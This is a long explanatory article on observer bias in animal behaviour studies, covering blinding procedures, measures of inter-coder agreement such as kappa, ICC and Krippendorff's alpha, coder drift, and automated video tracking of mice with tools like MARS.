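The share of kin recognition papers that mention blinding barely changed in two decades, although several authors had urged their colleagues to work blind. Holman's text search also found no change in the frequency of blinding from 2000 onwards. All these figures count papers that mention blinding, so the true rates may be somewhat higher, and some of the studies measured things that did not need blinding.

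Holman's search for pairs avoids the last problem. The team started each search from a blind study and looked for experiments similar enough that the researchers had as much reason to work blind. In 73 of 93 cases, the first comparable paper they found was not blind.

Combining many studies does not help much when so few are blind, because almost all the results being averaged are unblinded. Holman and colleagues recommend that anyone combining studies should record which ones were blind and test whether blinding makes a difference. But if 6.3 per cent of animal behaviour studies are blind, a review of 50 would have only about three blind studies to compare with the rest.

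## How blinding is done and checked

Blinding mostly means dividing up the work so that whoever knows an animal's group never handles, films or scores it. Suppose that the shelter's test of the calming spray includes 40 dogs, 20 of which get the spray, and that each dog meets a stranger in front of a camera. Someone in the shelter's office keeps the only list of which dogs got the spray and has no other part in the study.

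### One study from start to finish

| Step | Who must not know | What they must not know | How to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Whoever picks the dogs | Which group the next dog will join | The office draws up a random list |
| Treatment and care | Whoever sprays, feeds and walks the dogs | What is in each bottle | Identical bottles, one numbered for each dog |
| Testing | The handler and the stranger | The dog's group | Neither of them sees the list |
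| Recording | Whoever runs the camera | The dog's group | Fixed camera, same length of film for every dog |
| Scoring | The coders | The dog's group and, ideally, the hypothesis | Coded clips in shuffled order |
| Exclusion | Whoever decides to drop a dog | The dog's group and score | Written rules, applied before scoring |
| Analysis | The analyst | Which group got the spray | New, random group names |

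The list assigning animals to groups has to be secret as well as random, because someone who knows that the next bottle holds the real spray may pass over a nervous dog. For *A qualitative study of the barriers to using blinding in in vivo experiments* (2022), Karp, Pearl and colleagues interviewed 32 researchers in Britain about 30 experiments on living animals. In one experiment, the researchers had put the animals in poorer condition into the control group to avoid losing them during the treatment.

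Each dog needs its own bottle number. If the bottles were marked A and B, the handler would know which dogs were in the same group, and might soon decide that the A dogs were the relaxed ones. Karp and colleagues rate group codes as weak blinding for this reason. Randomisation alone does not prevent bias at this stage. A researcher who fails to empty a syringe in one go may try again if they know it contains the drug, but stop if they know it contains only salt water. Karp and colleagues also found that researchers often thought randomisation was enough protection.

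Kennel staff should treat all the dogs alike. If the spray made dogs thirsty, every dog should get extra water, because giving it to only one group would reveal which dogs were treated and might also change how the dogs behaved. Staff can also learn the groups by accident, for example from the card on the cage, which in animal laboratories often names the treatment.

In tests with a right answer, such as finding food under a cup, the handler must not know the answer either. A screen or blindfold is more reliable than telling handlers not to look, since some ManyDogs handlers kept their eyes open. It is even better if the person who hid the food leaves and someone who doesn't know where it is runs the test.

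After filming, the office gives each clip a random number and shuffles the clips. If the coder becomes stricter during the afternoon, the shuffling spreads the change across both groups. Muting the clips removes the handler's remarks, and cropping them removes whiteboards and kennel numbers. But a growl is evidence about friendliness, so here it would be better to keep the sound and ask the handler to stay silent.

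Holman and colleagues recommend hiding a study's purpose and expected outcome from coders, as well as which group each subject is in. A coder who doesn't know the study is testing a spray has no reason to favour dogs with damp fur. Coders will still form their own theories, so it is worth asking them afterwards what they thought the study was about.

Someone also has to decide whether to exclude a dog that slipped its lead halfway through the test. If they know its group and its score, they may find a reason to drop an unfriendly sprayed dog and keep an unfriendly unsprayed one. Researchers can prevent this by writing down the rules for exclusion in advance, but few papers describe such rules properly. *Still to ARRIVE at adequate reporting of orthodontic studies involving animal models* examined 384 animal studies in orthodontics and found that 106 described their exclusion rules adequately.

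The analyst also makes choices, about missing scores, extreme values and which statistical test to use. Calling the groups W and X hides which one got the spray, but the analyst can still see the difference between them and make the choices that widen it. Karp and colleagues therefore recommend combining random group names with an independent analyst. Another method is to give the analyst several data sets, only one of them real, and reveal which one is real after the analyst has made every choice.

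This takes fewer people than the table might suggest. One person has to know the groups, and anyone who doesn't can do several of the other jobs. *Whole Animal Experiments Should Be More Like Human Randomized Controlled Trials* warns against small teams in which the people who give the treatment also assess the animals and analyse the data. That is serious when they know which treatment they are giving, and coding the bottles greatly reduces the problem.

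### When the group is in plain sight

Some treatments are easy to recognise. Researchers can hide a coloured drug in an opaque syringe, but anyone injecting a thicker liquid will feel the difference. Karp and colleagues suggest that a co-worker with no stake in the result should give those injections. This only partly solves the problem, because junior staff usually know what their boss hopes to find and may want to please them. In the shelter, staff could dampen every dog's fur so that wetness doesn't reveal which ones were sprayed, and a coder watching a video can't smell the spray.

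If the groups of animals look different, blinding has to rely on hiding the study's question from the scorer. *Reporting animal research* quotes a study that compared mouse strains with different coat colours. The researchers used video tracking software for one test of sociability. The other test had to be scored by hand, so they gave it to someone who did not know what the study was about.

When comparing species or sexes, researchers can still withhold their hypothesis from the coder. The coder will see that one animal is a wolf and another is a dog, but need not know which species the researchers expect to do better. Researchers can choose measures that require little judgement, such as the number of seconds before the animal touches the food. They can also have two coders score every clip, one who expects the dogs to do better and one who expects the wolves to. If both coders find the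 same difference between the species, their expectations probably did not produce it. Software that reduces each animal to a few moving points hides its coat, although its gait may still reveal its species or sex.

Field researchers often have to recognise every animal in their study to keep useful records, so they can't score the animals' behaviour blind. The best partial measure is to film the animals and have someone who has never met them rescore a sample of the recordings blind. Suppose a primatologist has scored 600 clips for boldness, and a computer picks 60 of them at random for an outsider to score. In those 60 clips, the primatologist's scores are 1.5 points higher for high-ranking monkeys than for low-ranking ones, and the outsider's are only 0.5 points higher. The extra point may come from the primatologist's expectations, or from experience that helped them notice things the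 outsider missed. The sample has to be random because researchers choosing the clips themselves might pick the clearest ones, which everyone would score alike.

If filming is impossible, researchers can still keep some facts from the people who take the notes. In a study of early maternal loss, a field assistant can know every monkey by name without knowing which ones lost their mothers.

Ratings by owners and keepers are the hardest to blind. A keeper can't forget an ape's history, but can rate the ape before seeing its test results, without hearing the other keepers' opinions or knowing the hypothesis. Agreeing beforehand on what counts as "bold" also helps. In *Observer bias*, Ruxton and Colegrave recommend setting clear criteria in advance for marking talks, where blinding would not help.

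Researchers can then compare the keeper's ratings with blind scores from a filmed test. Someone else must handle the animal in the test so the keeper can't cue it. If the ratings predict the blind scores, they contain real information about the animals. If they do not, the ratings may still be right, because a short test can miss what a keeper has seen.

### Checking that the blinding held

Tuyttens and colleagues recommend testing whether blinding was effective. The simplest way is to ask the coders, once they have finished scoring, to guess which group each animal was in. Suppose that the shelter's coder makes these guesses:

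| | Guessed "sprayed" | Guessed "unsprayed" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 sprayed dogs | 15 | 5 |
| 20 unsprayed dogs | 6 | 14 |

The coder is right about 15 + 14 = 29 dogs out of 40. Someone guessing at random would get about 20 right, with a standard deviation of

√(40 × ½ × ½) ≈ 3.2

so 29 is nearly three standard deviations above chance. Random guessing would do this well only about three times in a thousand. The coder evidently had some information about the groups.

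However, that information may have come from the effect the study was trying to measure. If the spray works, sprayed dogs will be friendlier, and a coder who suspects this will guess "sprayed" whenever a dog is friendly. Suppose the spray raised scores by 2.4 points, or 1.2 standard deviations. A coder who guessed "sprayed" for every dog of above-average friendliness would then be right about 73 per cent of the time, or for 29 dogs out of 40, from the dogs' behaviour alone. If the spray raised scores by only 0.8 points, the same strategy would get about 23 right, so 29 correct guesses would look more suspicious.

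To tell a real effect from a leak, researchers can ask the coder to explain each guess. "It wagged its tail" suggests a real effect, while "its fur was wet" suggests a leak. Researchers can also show other footage to people who are not scoring the dogs. If those people can guess the groups from film taken before the spraying, something other than the spray must differ between the groups, such as the room or the time of day. Film taken after the spraying but before the stranger arrives would reveal damp fur, although a dog that the spray had calmed might already look different.

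Dropping the 29 dogs whose treatment the coder guessed correctly and analysing the rest could bias the result. If the coder guessed from friendliness, the remaining dogs would be five unfriendly sprayed ones and six friendly unsprayed ones, so a spray that worked would seem to make dogs less friendly.

A result close to chance does not prove that the blinding held. A coder who recognised four of 40 dogs and guessed the other 36 at random would get about 22 right, which guessing alone could easily produce. The coder's scores for those four dogs could still be biased.

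Knowing a subject's group biases coders only if they expect it to matter, so researchers should also ask coders what they expect. Keaney and colleagues found the link between expectation and peck counts only because they asked their students what they expected.

### What guidelines require and whether researchers comply

Version 2.0 of the ARRIVE guidelines requires authors to say who knew the group assignments at each stage: allocation, the experiment itself, outcome assessment and analysis. *Reporting animal research* adds that authors should specify what those people were blind to, and should say so and explain why if nobody was blind at some stage. *Rigor Me This* recommends a written explanation if the experimenter could have worked out the group from a treatment's colour or smell.

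Such detail matters because "double-blind" has no single agreed meaning. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that medical trial authors gave 15 different meanings when asked what they meant by the term, and most thought theirs was the usual one. The CONSORT guidelines for reporting trials now tell authors to stop using it.

*Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* urges authors, reviewers and editors in animal behaviour to make sure that every paper reports at least one of two safeguards, blind scoring or good agreement between independent coders. The two are not equivalent, because coders who know the groups and share an expectation can agree and both be wrong. Fewer than 10 per cent of the animal behaviour articles reviewed reported these safeguards, compared with more than 80 per cent in a journal on human infants. Infants also can't speak and are hard to interpret, so the difficulty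 of the work doesn't explain the gap. *Minimizing observer bias in animal behavior studies revisited* (Freeberg, Benson and Burghardt, 2024) reported improvement, but "a long way to go".

In 2015 the journal *Behavioral Ecology and Sociobiology* began to require authors to state whether they had used blind methods. Traniello and Bakker (2015), the journal's editors, announced the rule in *Minimizing observer bias in behavioral research*. They explained that working unblinded would not in itself lead to rejection, because they did not want to burden researchers whose work makes blinding impractical. For such cases, the journal's *Submission guidelines* offer a model sentence saying that data could not be recorded blind because the study followed individual animals in the field. Following individual animals often does prevent blind recording, but it does not explain why nobody rescored a sample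 of film or analysed the data blind.

Disclosure rules seem to increase disclosure more than they increase blinding, though disclosure alone still helps readers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research improve reporting?* compared papers published in these journals before and after such a change. The share of animal studies that reported blinding at allocation or outcome assessment rose from 4 to 22.8 per cent. After the change, 63 per cent discussed blinding in some way, so about 40 per cent mentioned it without reporting it at either stage.

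Karp and colleagues cite an automated search of more than 50,000 animal research papers published in 2018, of which only 12 per cent gave any information about blinding. When developers tested ARRIVE 2.0, researchers who had not worked blind were often reluctant to say so in print, so most papers that don't mention blinding probably describe work done without it. In the interviews, where researchers could speak in confidence, only two of the 30 experiments had some blinding at all four stages.

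### Objections from researchers

Many researchers object that blinding takes people and time they don't have. Tuyttens and colleagues surveyed congress delegates, who rated blinding the people who record data as the most effective protection against bias but gave it a far lower rating for feasibility. They considered objective methods and clear definitions nearly as effective and easier to arrange. Scoring every recording blind may well be impractical in a large field study, but rescoring one clip in ten takes much less work. Skipping blind analysis is harder to excuse, because it requires only a colleague to rename the groups.

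Karp and colleagues found that researchers also feared mistakes. If someone loses the list or fills the wrong bottle, the team may discover this only at the end and have to discard weeks of work. Teams can give the facility manager or the vet a copy in case the list is lost, which also lets the vet look up an animal's treatment in an emergency. Blinding can still conflict with animal care. Staff may tolerate a hunched posture for a day or two in an animal on a cancer drug, but put down an untreated animal with the same symptom because nothing explains the posture. Karp and colleagues accept that, for this reason, some experiments can't be fully blind, and recommend deciding beforehand who will learn the groups and when.

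Blinding can matter even for measurements that some researchers consider too objective to need it, such as cell counts. In the "memory of water" affair, researchers reported that immune cells responded to antibody solutions so dilute that no antibody remained. The effect disappeared when the people counting the cells worked blind.

The most serious objection to blinding is that experts need context to interpret what they see. Many pathologists resist reading tissue slides blind because they must first learn what normal tissue looks like in that experiment. Karp and colleagues describe two readings of the same slides from the US National Cancer Institute. The first readers, who did not mention blinding, attributed 23 types of tumour to the treatment. The second readers were blinded and attributed none to it. The blinded readers might have missed real tumours, so the comparison alone does not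 show which reading was right, but the disagreement is too large to ignore.

An international group of pathologists has proposed a compromise in which the expert first reads all the slides with full information, to learn what is normal and decide what counts as abnormal, and then rereads the subtle or borderline cases blind. The second reading guards against bias in these cases, but the expert still decides which cases are borderline while unblinded. Animal behaviour researchers can often avoid this problem by training coders on labelled clips of other animals, then giving them the study's clips without labels.

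A coder may also need context to interpret a single clip. A monkey that walks up to a larger male may be bold, or may be greeting its brother. The coder can know that the two are brothers without knowing which group either belongs to. If a useful fact would reveal the group, the coder can score the clip without it, record that score permanently, then learn the fact and score the clip again. Forensic scientists call this sequential unblinding. Comparing the two scores shows how much the fact changed the coder's judgement, and anyone who thinks the first score missed something can watch the clip and dispute the score.

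## Agreement between coders and what it misses

A blind coder can still be careless, or can use the word "aggressive" in a way that nobody else would. To check for this, researchers have two or more people score the same material independently and then measure inter-coder agreement, meaning how closely their scores match. Scores that depend mainly on who is scoring are of little use for describing the animal. Even random disagreement adds noise that hides real differences between groups, so a team needs more animals to find them.

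### Writing and teaching a coding scheme

Coders work from a coding scheme, which animal researchers usually call an ethogram. It defines each behaviour to record, including cases that seem trivial until someone has to score them. *BRAVO* (Neadle, Motes-Rodrigo and colleagues, 2025), a guide to checking agreement on video recordings, gives the example of an ape that brushes an object with its hand, stops for two seconds to eat and then touches the object again. The coder needs to know which contact starts the behaviour.

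New coders then practise on recordings that someone else has already scored. Munch, Wapstra and colleagues (2019), in *What are we measuring?*, trained six students to rate videos of 38 Labradors from the Australian customs service's detection dog programme. They used five-point scales for qualities such as a dog's persistence in searching for a scented towel. Each student got a written description of every rating and a spoken explanation, and watched eight videos while learning what scores the service's trainers had given. The students then rated 12 more without seeing the trainers' scores. All six matched those scores exactly at least 70 per cent of the time, the standard for going on to the real data. The training took about two hours.

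### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of clips to which two coders give the same score. It is useful during training, but it overstates reliability because two people who guess will also agree on some clips. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For a yes-or-no behaviour, chance agreement is the probability that both coders would say "yes" plus the probability that both would say "no", if each kept to their usual share of each answer but gave the answers at random. In an example from Neadle and colleagues, one coder says "yes" to 50 of 100 clips, the other says "yes" to 60, and they agree on 86. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, so

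kappa = (0.86 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.72

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. Many researchers accept anything above 0.6. Harvey, in *A Simple Guide to Inter-rater, Intra-rater and Test-retest Reliability for Animal Behaviour*, calls such thresholds arbitrary and suggests requiring more than 0.8 when the scores are used for decisions with serious consequences, such as which animals to breed from.

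Published kappas are worth checking by hand, since even these two guides contain slips. Neadle and colleagues print a standard error of about 0.007 for their example, but their formula gives 0.069. The true kappa could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.86, and the lower end would fail the usual standard. Harvey gives a kappa of 0.64 for two coders who agree on 53 of 72 observations, but the counts in the example produce 0.47, which lowers the result from "good" to "moderate" on the scale in the same guide.

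Kappa can be low for a rare behaviour even when coders agree on almost every clip. Here are two invented sets of 100 clips:

| | Biting is common | Biting is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders recorded a bite | 46 | 2 |
| Only coder A did | 4 | 4 |
| Only coder B did | 4 | 4 |
| Neither did | 46 | 90 |
| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 89% |
| Kappa | 0.84 | 0.29 |

Some statisticians see this drop as a flaw in kappa and prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the rare bites. Neadle and colleagues recommend AC1 for rare behaviours when a very small sample is unavoidable. But if the study is about biting, 0.29 describes the coders' agreement more fairly than 0.91, because they agreed on only two of the ten clips in which either of them saw a bite. The four counts are more informative than either statistic and take up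 little space in a paper.

Coders can agree on most recordings simply because a behaviour is rare. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Non-Specialist Observers in the Behavioural Assessment*, three observers scored 217 videos of Asian elephants. All three agreed on how often the elephant tested an object with its foot in 191 videos, but in 188 of those, nobody recorded the behaviour at all. At least one observer recorded it in the other 29 videos, and all three agreed on the count in only three.

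The choice of statistic can also decide whether a measure looks reliable. In *Behaviour and welfare assessment of autochthonous slow-growing rabbits*, two observers' scores for walking had an AC1 of 0.93 but a rank correlation of only 0.20. For smelling the cage bars, AC1 was 0.49 and the correlation was 0.84. Walking therefore looks like the more reliable measure if only AC1 is reported, and the less reliable one if only the correlation is.

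### Ratings and larger teams of coders

Ordinary kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as bad a mismatch as a 1 against a 5. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses. For ratings that researchers treat as numbers, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between animals:

ICC = variance between animals ÷ (variance between animals + variance between coders + leftover variance)

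Suppose one coder gives three dogs scores of 4, 8 and 6, and another gives the same dogs 6, 10 and 8. The variance between the dogs is 4, the variance between the coders is 2 and nothing is left over, so the ICC is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Researchers who only want to know whether the coders rank the dogs the same way can leave out the variance between the coders, and the ICC becomes 1. This version, called consistency, is reasonable if both coders score every dog. If each coder scores different dogs, the two-point gap between the coders will appear in the data as a difference between the dogs.

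If one coder always scores a fixed amount higher than another, the correlation between their scores is still 1. *Effects of Human Presence and Voice on the Behaviour of Shelter Dogs* therefore tested separately for such differences. It also dropped one behaviour, approaching, because the correlation between observers was only 0.31. If the animals are all much alike, an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) can be low even when the coders are careful.

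Averaging several coders' ratings cancels some of their individual errors, which raises the ICC. The students who rated the Labradors had an average ICC of 0.86, but this is the reliability of the mean of all six students' ratings. Reversing the Spearman–Brown formula suggests that a single student's ratings would have had a reliability of about 0.5. The lower figure is the relevant one for most animal studies, since they often use a single coder.

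Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of coders and for incomplete data. A field station might have five assistants, of whom only two or three see any given monkey. Alpha uses every pair of scores that the assistants gave to the same monkey and leaves out monkeys that only one of them scored. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement, for example by counting any mismatch between categories or by taking the squared difference between ratings.

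| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two coders, categories in no particular order | Kappa |
| Two coders, ordered categories | Weighted kappa |
| Two or more coders, numerical ratings | ICC |
| Many coders, or gaps in the data | Krippendorff's alpha |

### When coders share an expectation

Suppose a team suspects that a drug makes mice aggressive, though in fact it has no effect. The team films 50 treated mice and 50 controls. In each group, 20 clips show clear aggression, 20 clearly show none, and 10 show something ambiguous, such as a shove that could be play. Two coders label every clip as aggressive or not, and they always get the clear ones right.

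If both coders are blind and label the ambiguous clips at random, they agree on the 80 clear clips and on about 10 of the 20 ambiguous ones, for 90 per cent agreement. Each labels about half of all clips aggressive, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.80. Each labels about 25 of the 50 mice in each group aggressive and correctly finds no difference between the groups.

Now suppose both coders know which mice received the drug and expect it to work. They label all ten ambiguous treated clips aggressive and all ten ambiguous control clips not aggressive. They agree on every clip, so kappa is 1.00, but they record aggression in 60 per cent of the treated mice and 40 per cent of the controls, a difference of 20 percentage points that is entirely false.

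| What the coders know and expect | Agreement | Kappa | Recorded difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are blind | 90% | 0.80 | 0 points |
| Both know the groups and follow their expectation on 70% of ambiguous clips | 92% | 0.83 | 8 points |
| Both know the groups and always follow it | 100% | 1.00 | 20 points |
| Both know the groups but expect opposite results | 80% | 0.60 | 20 points in opposite directions, averaging 0 |
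| One is blind, the other knows and always follows the expectation | 90% | 0.80 | 0 for the blind coder, 20 for the other |

Agreement measures consistency, and a shared expectation makes coders more consistent. The coders with opposite expectations have the lowest kappa in the table, but the average of their scores is correct. The second row shows a more realistic danger. With 100 clips, the standard error of kappa is about 0.06, so nobody could tell a kappa of 0.83 from one of 0.80, but the data in that row contain a false difference of 8 points.

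The last row shows why a good kappa between a blind coder and an informed one is not enough. The kappa is the same as for two blind coders, but the ten disagreements follow a pattern. When the two disagree about a treated mouse, it is always the informed coder who recorded aggression, and when they disagree about a control, it is always the blind coder. Two blind coders would disagree in both directions in each group.

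Agreement between blind coders is still useful because it indicates how much room there is for bias. If they code ambiguous clips at random, they disagree on about half of them, so the 10 per cent disagreement implies that about 20 per cent of clips are ambiguous. If expectation affects only ambiguous clips, the false difference can't be larger than that share. Clearer definitions reduce the share, and so protect against shared expectations as well as random error.

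Balph and Balph, in *On the Psychology of Watching Birds*, quote a similar warning from Rosenthal that repeated observations made with the same expectation may all be wrong together. They also report that in the flatworm experiment, observers who expected active worms recorded an average of 49 turns in 100 trials, while those who expected inactive worms recorded 10. Two observers from the same group would probably have agreed much better with each other than with anyone from the other group, although the averages don't show how much individuals varied.

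### Coders with the same teacher

Coders can also make the same mistakes even when they don't know which group each subject is in. If they were all taught that a wagging tail is always friendly, they will all score a stiff, high wag as friendly, and their agreement will be excellent. Neadle and colleagues call agreement that comes from training in the same laboratory "pseudoreliability". They warn that a second coder is often a student who has heard the main researcher discuss the study at laboratory meetings. Balph and Balph mention several studies in which observers' scores showed no bias until the observers had discussed patterns in the data.

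The detection dog study is a partial test of this, because one researcher had trained the students and they had learned to match the service's trainers. On the tests for dogs aged three and six months, their ratings correlated with an independent expert's at 0.81 on average. However, the students agreed with the expert much more on one set of tests than on the other, even though they agreed with one another equally well on both. The expert had received the same training, so someone from outside might have disagreed more.

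Coders' scores also become more alike when they settle their disagreements together. For *A first exploratory comparison of the behaviour of wolves (Canis lupus) and wolf-dog hybrids*, the two experimenters trained together for about two weeks until they agreed 80 per cent of the time, and the coders later rewatched any video on which they disagreed. This can be a sensible way to choose the final score, but the resulting agreement is not evidence of reliability. The team therefore had someone who did not know the hypothesis rescore 10 per cent of one set of videos and 25 per cent of another. Kappa was 0.65 for fearful behaviour towards people and 0.78 for vigilance.

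### Drift and being checked

Coders' standards can change over months of work, which researchers call drift. *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management* measured it in people who rate how well children and teenagers function in daily life. After training, 315 practitioners' scores for behaviour had an average correlation of 0.953 with the correct answers. A year later the average was 0.885, and the scores varied much more between practitioners, so some had probably drifted a long way while others had hardly moved. After three years it was back up to 0.945, but only 193 practitioners remained in the analysis, and they may have been the more careful ones. On several other scales, the scores either barely changed or improved. A correlation also wouldn't show that a practitioner had become uniformly harsher.

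Drift is most dangerous when coders score one condition before another. If a field team records monkeys in the dry season and then in the wet season, a coder who scores the films as they arrive and gradually becomes stricter will make the monkeys seem calmer in the wet season. Two coders who talk every week may drift together, so their agreement stays high. Having each coder rescore some early clips, mixed in with new ones, would reveal the drift. *Check Inter-Rater Reliability*, advice from the makers of the video-coding program Datavyu, also recommends measuring agreement at the beginning, middle and end of a study.

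Rescoring also shows how much one animal's score must change before the change is likely to be real. This is useful for traits too. Harvey describes an eczema scale from 0 to 28 on which 95 per cent of repeat scores fell within 2.6 points of the first. On that scale a rise of 6 points probably reflects a real change, but it might not if repeat scores typically varied by 5.1 points. Harvey wants animal researchers to report how much repeat scores vary on their own scales.

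Coders may work more carefully when they know someone is checking them. In *The Greatest Show (Birds) on Earth*, a second observer was present for 32 per cent of data collection at a zoo. The main observer presumably knew which sessions these were, so the average agreement of 86 per cent may not apply to the other sessions. Teams that code from video can avoid this problem by waiting until the main coder has finished before choosing which clips to check.

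### What papers report and what they could add

Few animal behaviour papers have reported agreement between coders. Munch and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which Allison Kaufman and Robert Rosenthal read 100 articles in *Animal Behaviour* and found that 96 gave no estimate of agreement between observers. They also report that the review *Minimizing Observer Bias in Behavioral Studies* found reliability statistics in only 3.5 per cent of articles across five journals. The improvement that Freeberg and colleagues found in papers from 2020 extended to all five journals. Some journals now ask for agreement checks as well as blinding. Frontiers in Ethology, whose chief editor, Gordon Burghardt, led the first review, asks for blind testing and a check of agreement "wherever possible", and notes that video makes the check easy.

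The agreement figures that papers report are often hard to interpret. The zoo bird study divided the smaller of two observers' counts by the larger, which gives 100 per cent agreement even if one observer counts ten pecks in the morning and the other counts ten different pecks in the afternoon. *Validation of a behavior observation form for geese reared in agroforestry systems* reports excellent overall agreement, but agreement was poor or only fair for 8 of its 18 behaviours, and the second observer never noticed many of the rarest ones. Neadle and colleagues therefore ask for a separate figure for every variable in the analysis.

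They also recommend picking the second coder's clips at random and adding an equal number of "dummy" clips in which the main coder recorded nothing of interest. Without these, a second coder who works out that every clip contains a behaviour will look harder for one. The second coder knows that some clips may be empty but not how many. In their simulated study of 700 ape behaviours, the check required 105 clips.

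If agreement is too low, they say the team must revise the coding scheme, the main coder must score every video again, and a new second coder must check a new sample. Trying one assistant after another until the kappa is high enough would take much less work, but they rightly call that fishing.

Even with this procedure, the main coder can know which animals are in which group, so the kappa could arise as it does in the last row of the mouse table. Teams can check for this by counting disagreements separately for treated and control animals and noting which coder gave the higher score. They can also calculate the study's main result from each coder's scores on the shared clips. A sample of 105 clips is too small to reveal a slight bias, but it would usually reveal one as large as the 20 points in the example.

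## Automated tracking of behaviour

Two coders who share an expectation can agree perfectly and both be wrong. A computer program that scores video has no information about which animals got the drug or what the researchers hope to find, unless someone supplies it. It also applies the same rule to every frame, so the scoring doesn't drift over months of work. But people's expectations can still influence the rule while they are building the program.

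### From video to comparison

In a common test of mouse aggression, a resident mouse meets an intruder in its home cage. Scoring the video by hand takes three to four times as long as the video itself. *The Mouse Action Recognition System (MARS) software pipeline for automated analysis* (Segalin, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes MARS, a program that scores the video in steps.

MARS first locates each mouse by drawing a box around it in every frame. It needs one black mouse and one white one to tell them apart. The program follows both animals for the whole video, so nobody can choose which one to watch, whereas the students who counted pigeon pecks picked busy birds.

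The software then locates body parts, a step called pose estimation. MARS is already trained to mark seven points on each mouse seen from above, including the nose, ears and hips. For other animals and cages, researchers can use programs such as DeepLabCut or SLEAP. They mark the points they want on a sample of frames, and a neural network (a program that learns from examples) learns to find the same points in the rest. The output is a list of coordinates, so at this stage there is no rating of how happy a hen looks that the label "organic" could bias.

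Researchers need a way to turn a mouse's coordinates into named behaviours such as attack. One option is to write a rule. Segalin and colleagues counted an investigation as directed at the face if the resident's nose was on the head side of a line midway between the intruder's nose and neck. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, but the researcher chooses the cutoff.

Another option is a classifier, a program that learns from examples that people have labelled. MARS calculates 270 measurements from the points, such as speeds, distances and angles, and summarises them over windows of 0.1 to 0.7 seconds. It learns which combinations are associated with frames that a person labelled as attack, mounting or close investigation. It then applies this to every new video, whichever group the mouse belongs to.

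Researchers can also use unsupervised analysis, in which a program groups similar stretches of movement without labels. MoSeq, introduced in 2015, divides mouse behaviour into units shorter than a second, and Keypoint-MoSeq does the same from tracked body points. Such a program can't learn a person's idea of aggression from labels, but Segalin and colleagues note that its groups still depend on how researchers prepare the data. Someone also has to interpret the groups. For *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), an expert spent about 40 hours labelling 200 short clips, and the team still had to train another program to translate four models' groups into categories such as walking and rearing. Unsupervised analysis can therefore show that treated and control mice move differently without showing that either are more anxious. If the person naming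 the groups knows which ones are common in treated mice, scoring bias can return through the names they choose.

Segalin and colleagues ran MARS on 45 hours of encounters between male mice, some of them from lines with mutations associated with autism. Among mice housed in groups, those with a mutation in the gene *Chd8* attacked more than their unmutated littermates (eight mice per group, *p* = 0.037). MARS applied the same definition of attack to every mouse, but the team had dropped one control video because the intruder was unusually aggressive. That is a sensible reason, but one video can matter with so few mice, so someone who doesn't know the mouse's group should make the decision.

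| Step | Bias it reduces | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the animals | Watching whichever animal looks interesting | What to film, and from where |
| Locating body parts | Impressions of posture | Which points to track, and their position in the training frames |
| Naming behaviours | Expectations about a group, and drift | Definitions, labels and thresholds |
| Comparing groups | Very little | Exclusions, outcomes and statistical tests |

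### Equal rules and unequal errors

The same rule can produce different errors in different groups. Segalin and colleagues found that both MARS and people labelling the videos were less accurate when the behaviour came in short bouts. Suppose that two strains of mice each spend 100 seconds investigating the intruder, one in long bouts and the other in short ones. If the program misses 10 per cent of the time spent in long bouts and 30 per cent of the time spent in short ones, it will record 90 seconds for the first strain and 70 for the second, although the true times are equal.

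This could have affected one of the MARS results. Mice of the BTBR strain investigated intruders less than the comparison mice did, and in shorter bouts. The same laboratory had found this before with an older tracking system, so the difference is probably real, but MARS may have made it look larger than it is. To check, blind coders could label some videos from each strain, and the program's accuracy could be reported separately for each. Segalin and colleagues ran a similar check for mice with cables attached to their heads, and found no loss of accuracy once they had allowed for the length of bouts.

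### Whose labels the program learns

Pose estimation starts with people marking body parts on images. Segalin and colleagues paid online workers to mark 15,000 frames filmed from above and 15,000 filmed from the front, with five workers on each frame, and treated the median position as correct. In the view from above, 86 per cent of the workers' marks were within 5 millimetres of that position, but only 52 per cent were in the view from the front, where the mice often hide parts of each other. For MARS, the figures were 92 and 67 per cent. Some workers mistook a miniature microscope on a mouse's head for its nose, and the team looked for these errors and corrected them by hand.

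Experts also disagree when they label behaviour. Eight trained annotators labelled the same ten videos, using the same written definitions of attack, mounting and close investigation. They differed over when a behaviour began, when investigation turned into attack, and whether two bouts close together counted as one. Two of the eight recorded much longer bouts than the rest and were left out of the main analysis, which therefore understates how much trained people can differ.

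Each annotator seems to have had a fairly stable personal definition of each behaviour, so carelessness does not fully explain the differences between them. All eight labelled two of the videos again at least ten months later. An annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels was higher than the agreement between two different annotators in about 91 per cent of the possible comparisons for attack and 86 per cent for close investigation.

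Segalin and colleagues trained MARS to recognise behaviours using about seven hours of video labelled by one person, because classifiers trained on several people's labels had been less accurate. *Of Mice and Mates* (2023) also used one expert technician's labels, for lack of resources, and describes the resulting consistency as an advantage. A single labeller makes the program easier to train, but every laboratory that uses MARS without retraining it adopts its one labeller's definition of an attack. Segalin and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition, and provide tools for retraining the program on other people's labels.

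Sun, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The Multi-Agent Behavior Dataset*, tested how well programs can adapt to different labellers. Their dataset, CalMS21, contains over a million labelled frames of interacting mice. They scored programs with F1, which combines precision (the share of the program's "attack" frames that the person also labelled attack) and recall (the share of the person's attack frames that the program found):

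F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.7 has an F1 of 0.79.

| What the program had to reproduce | Basic program | Best competition entry |
|---|---|---|
| Labels by the person whose work it learned from | 0.79 | 0.86 |
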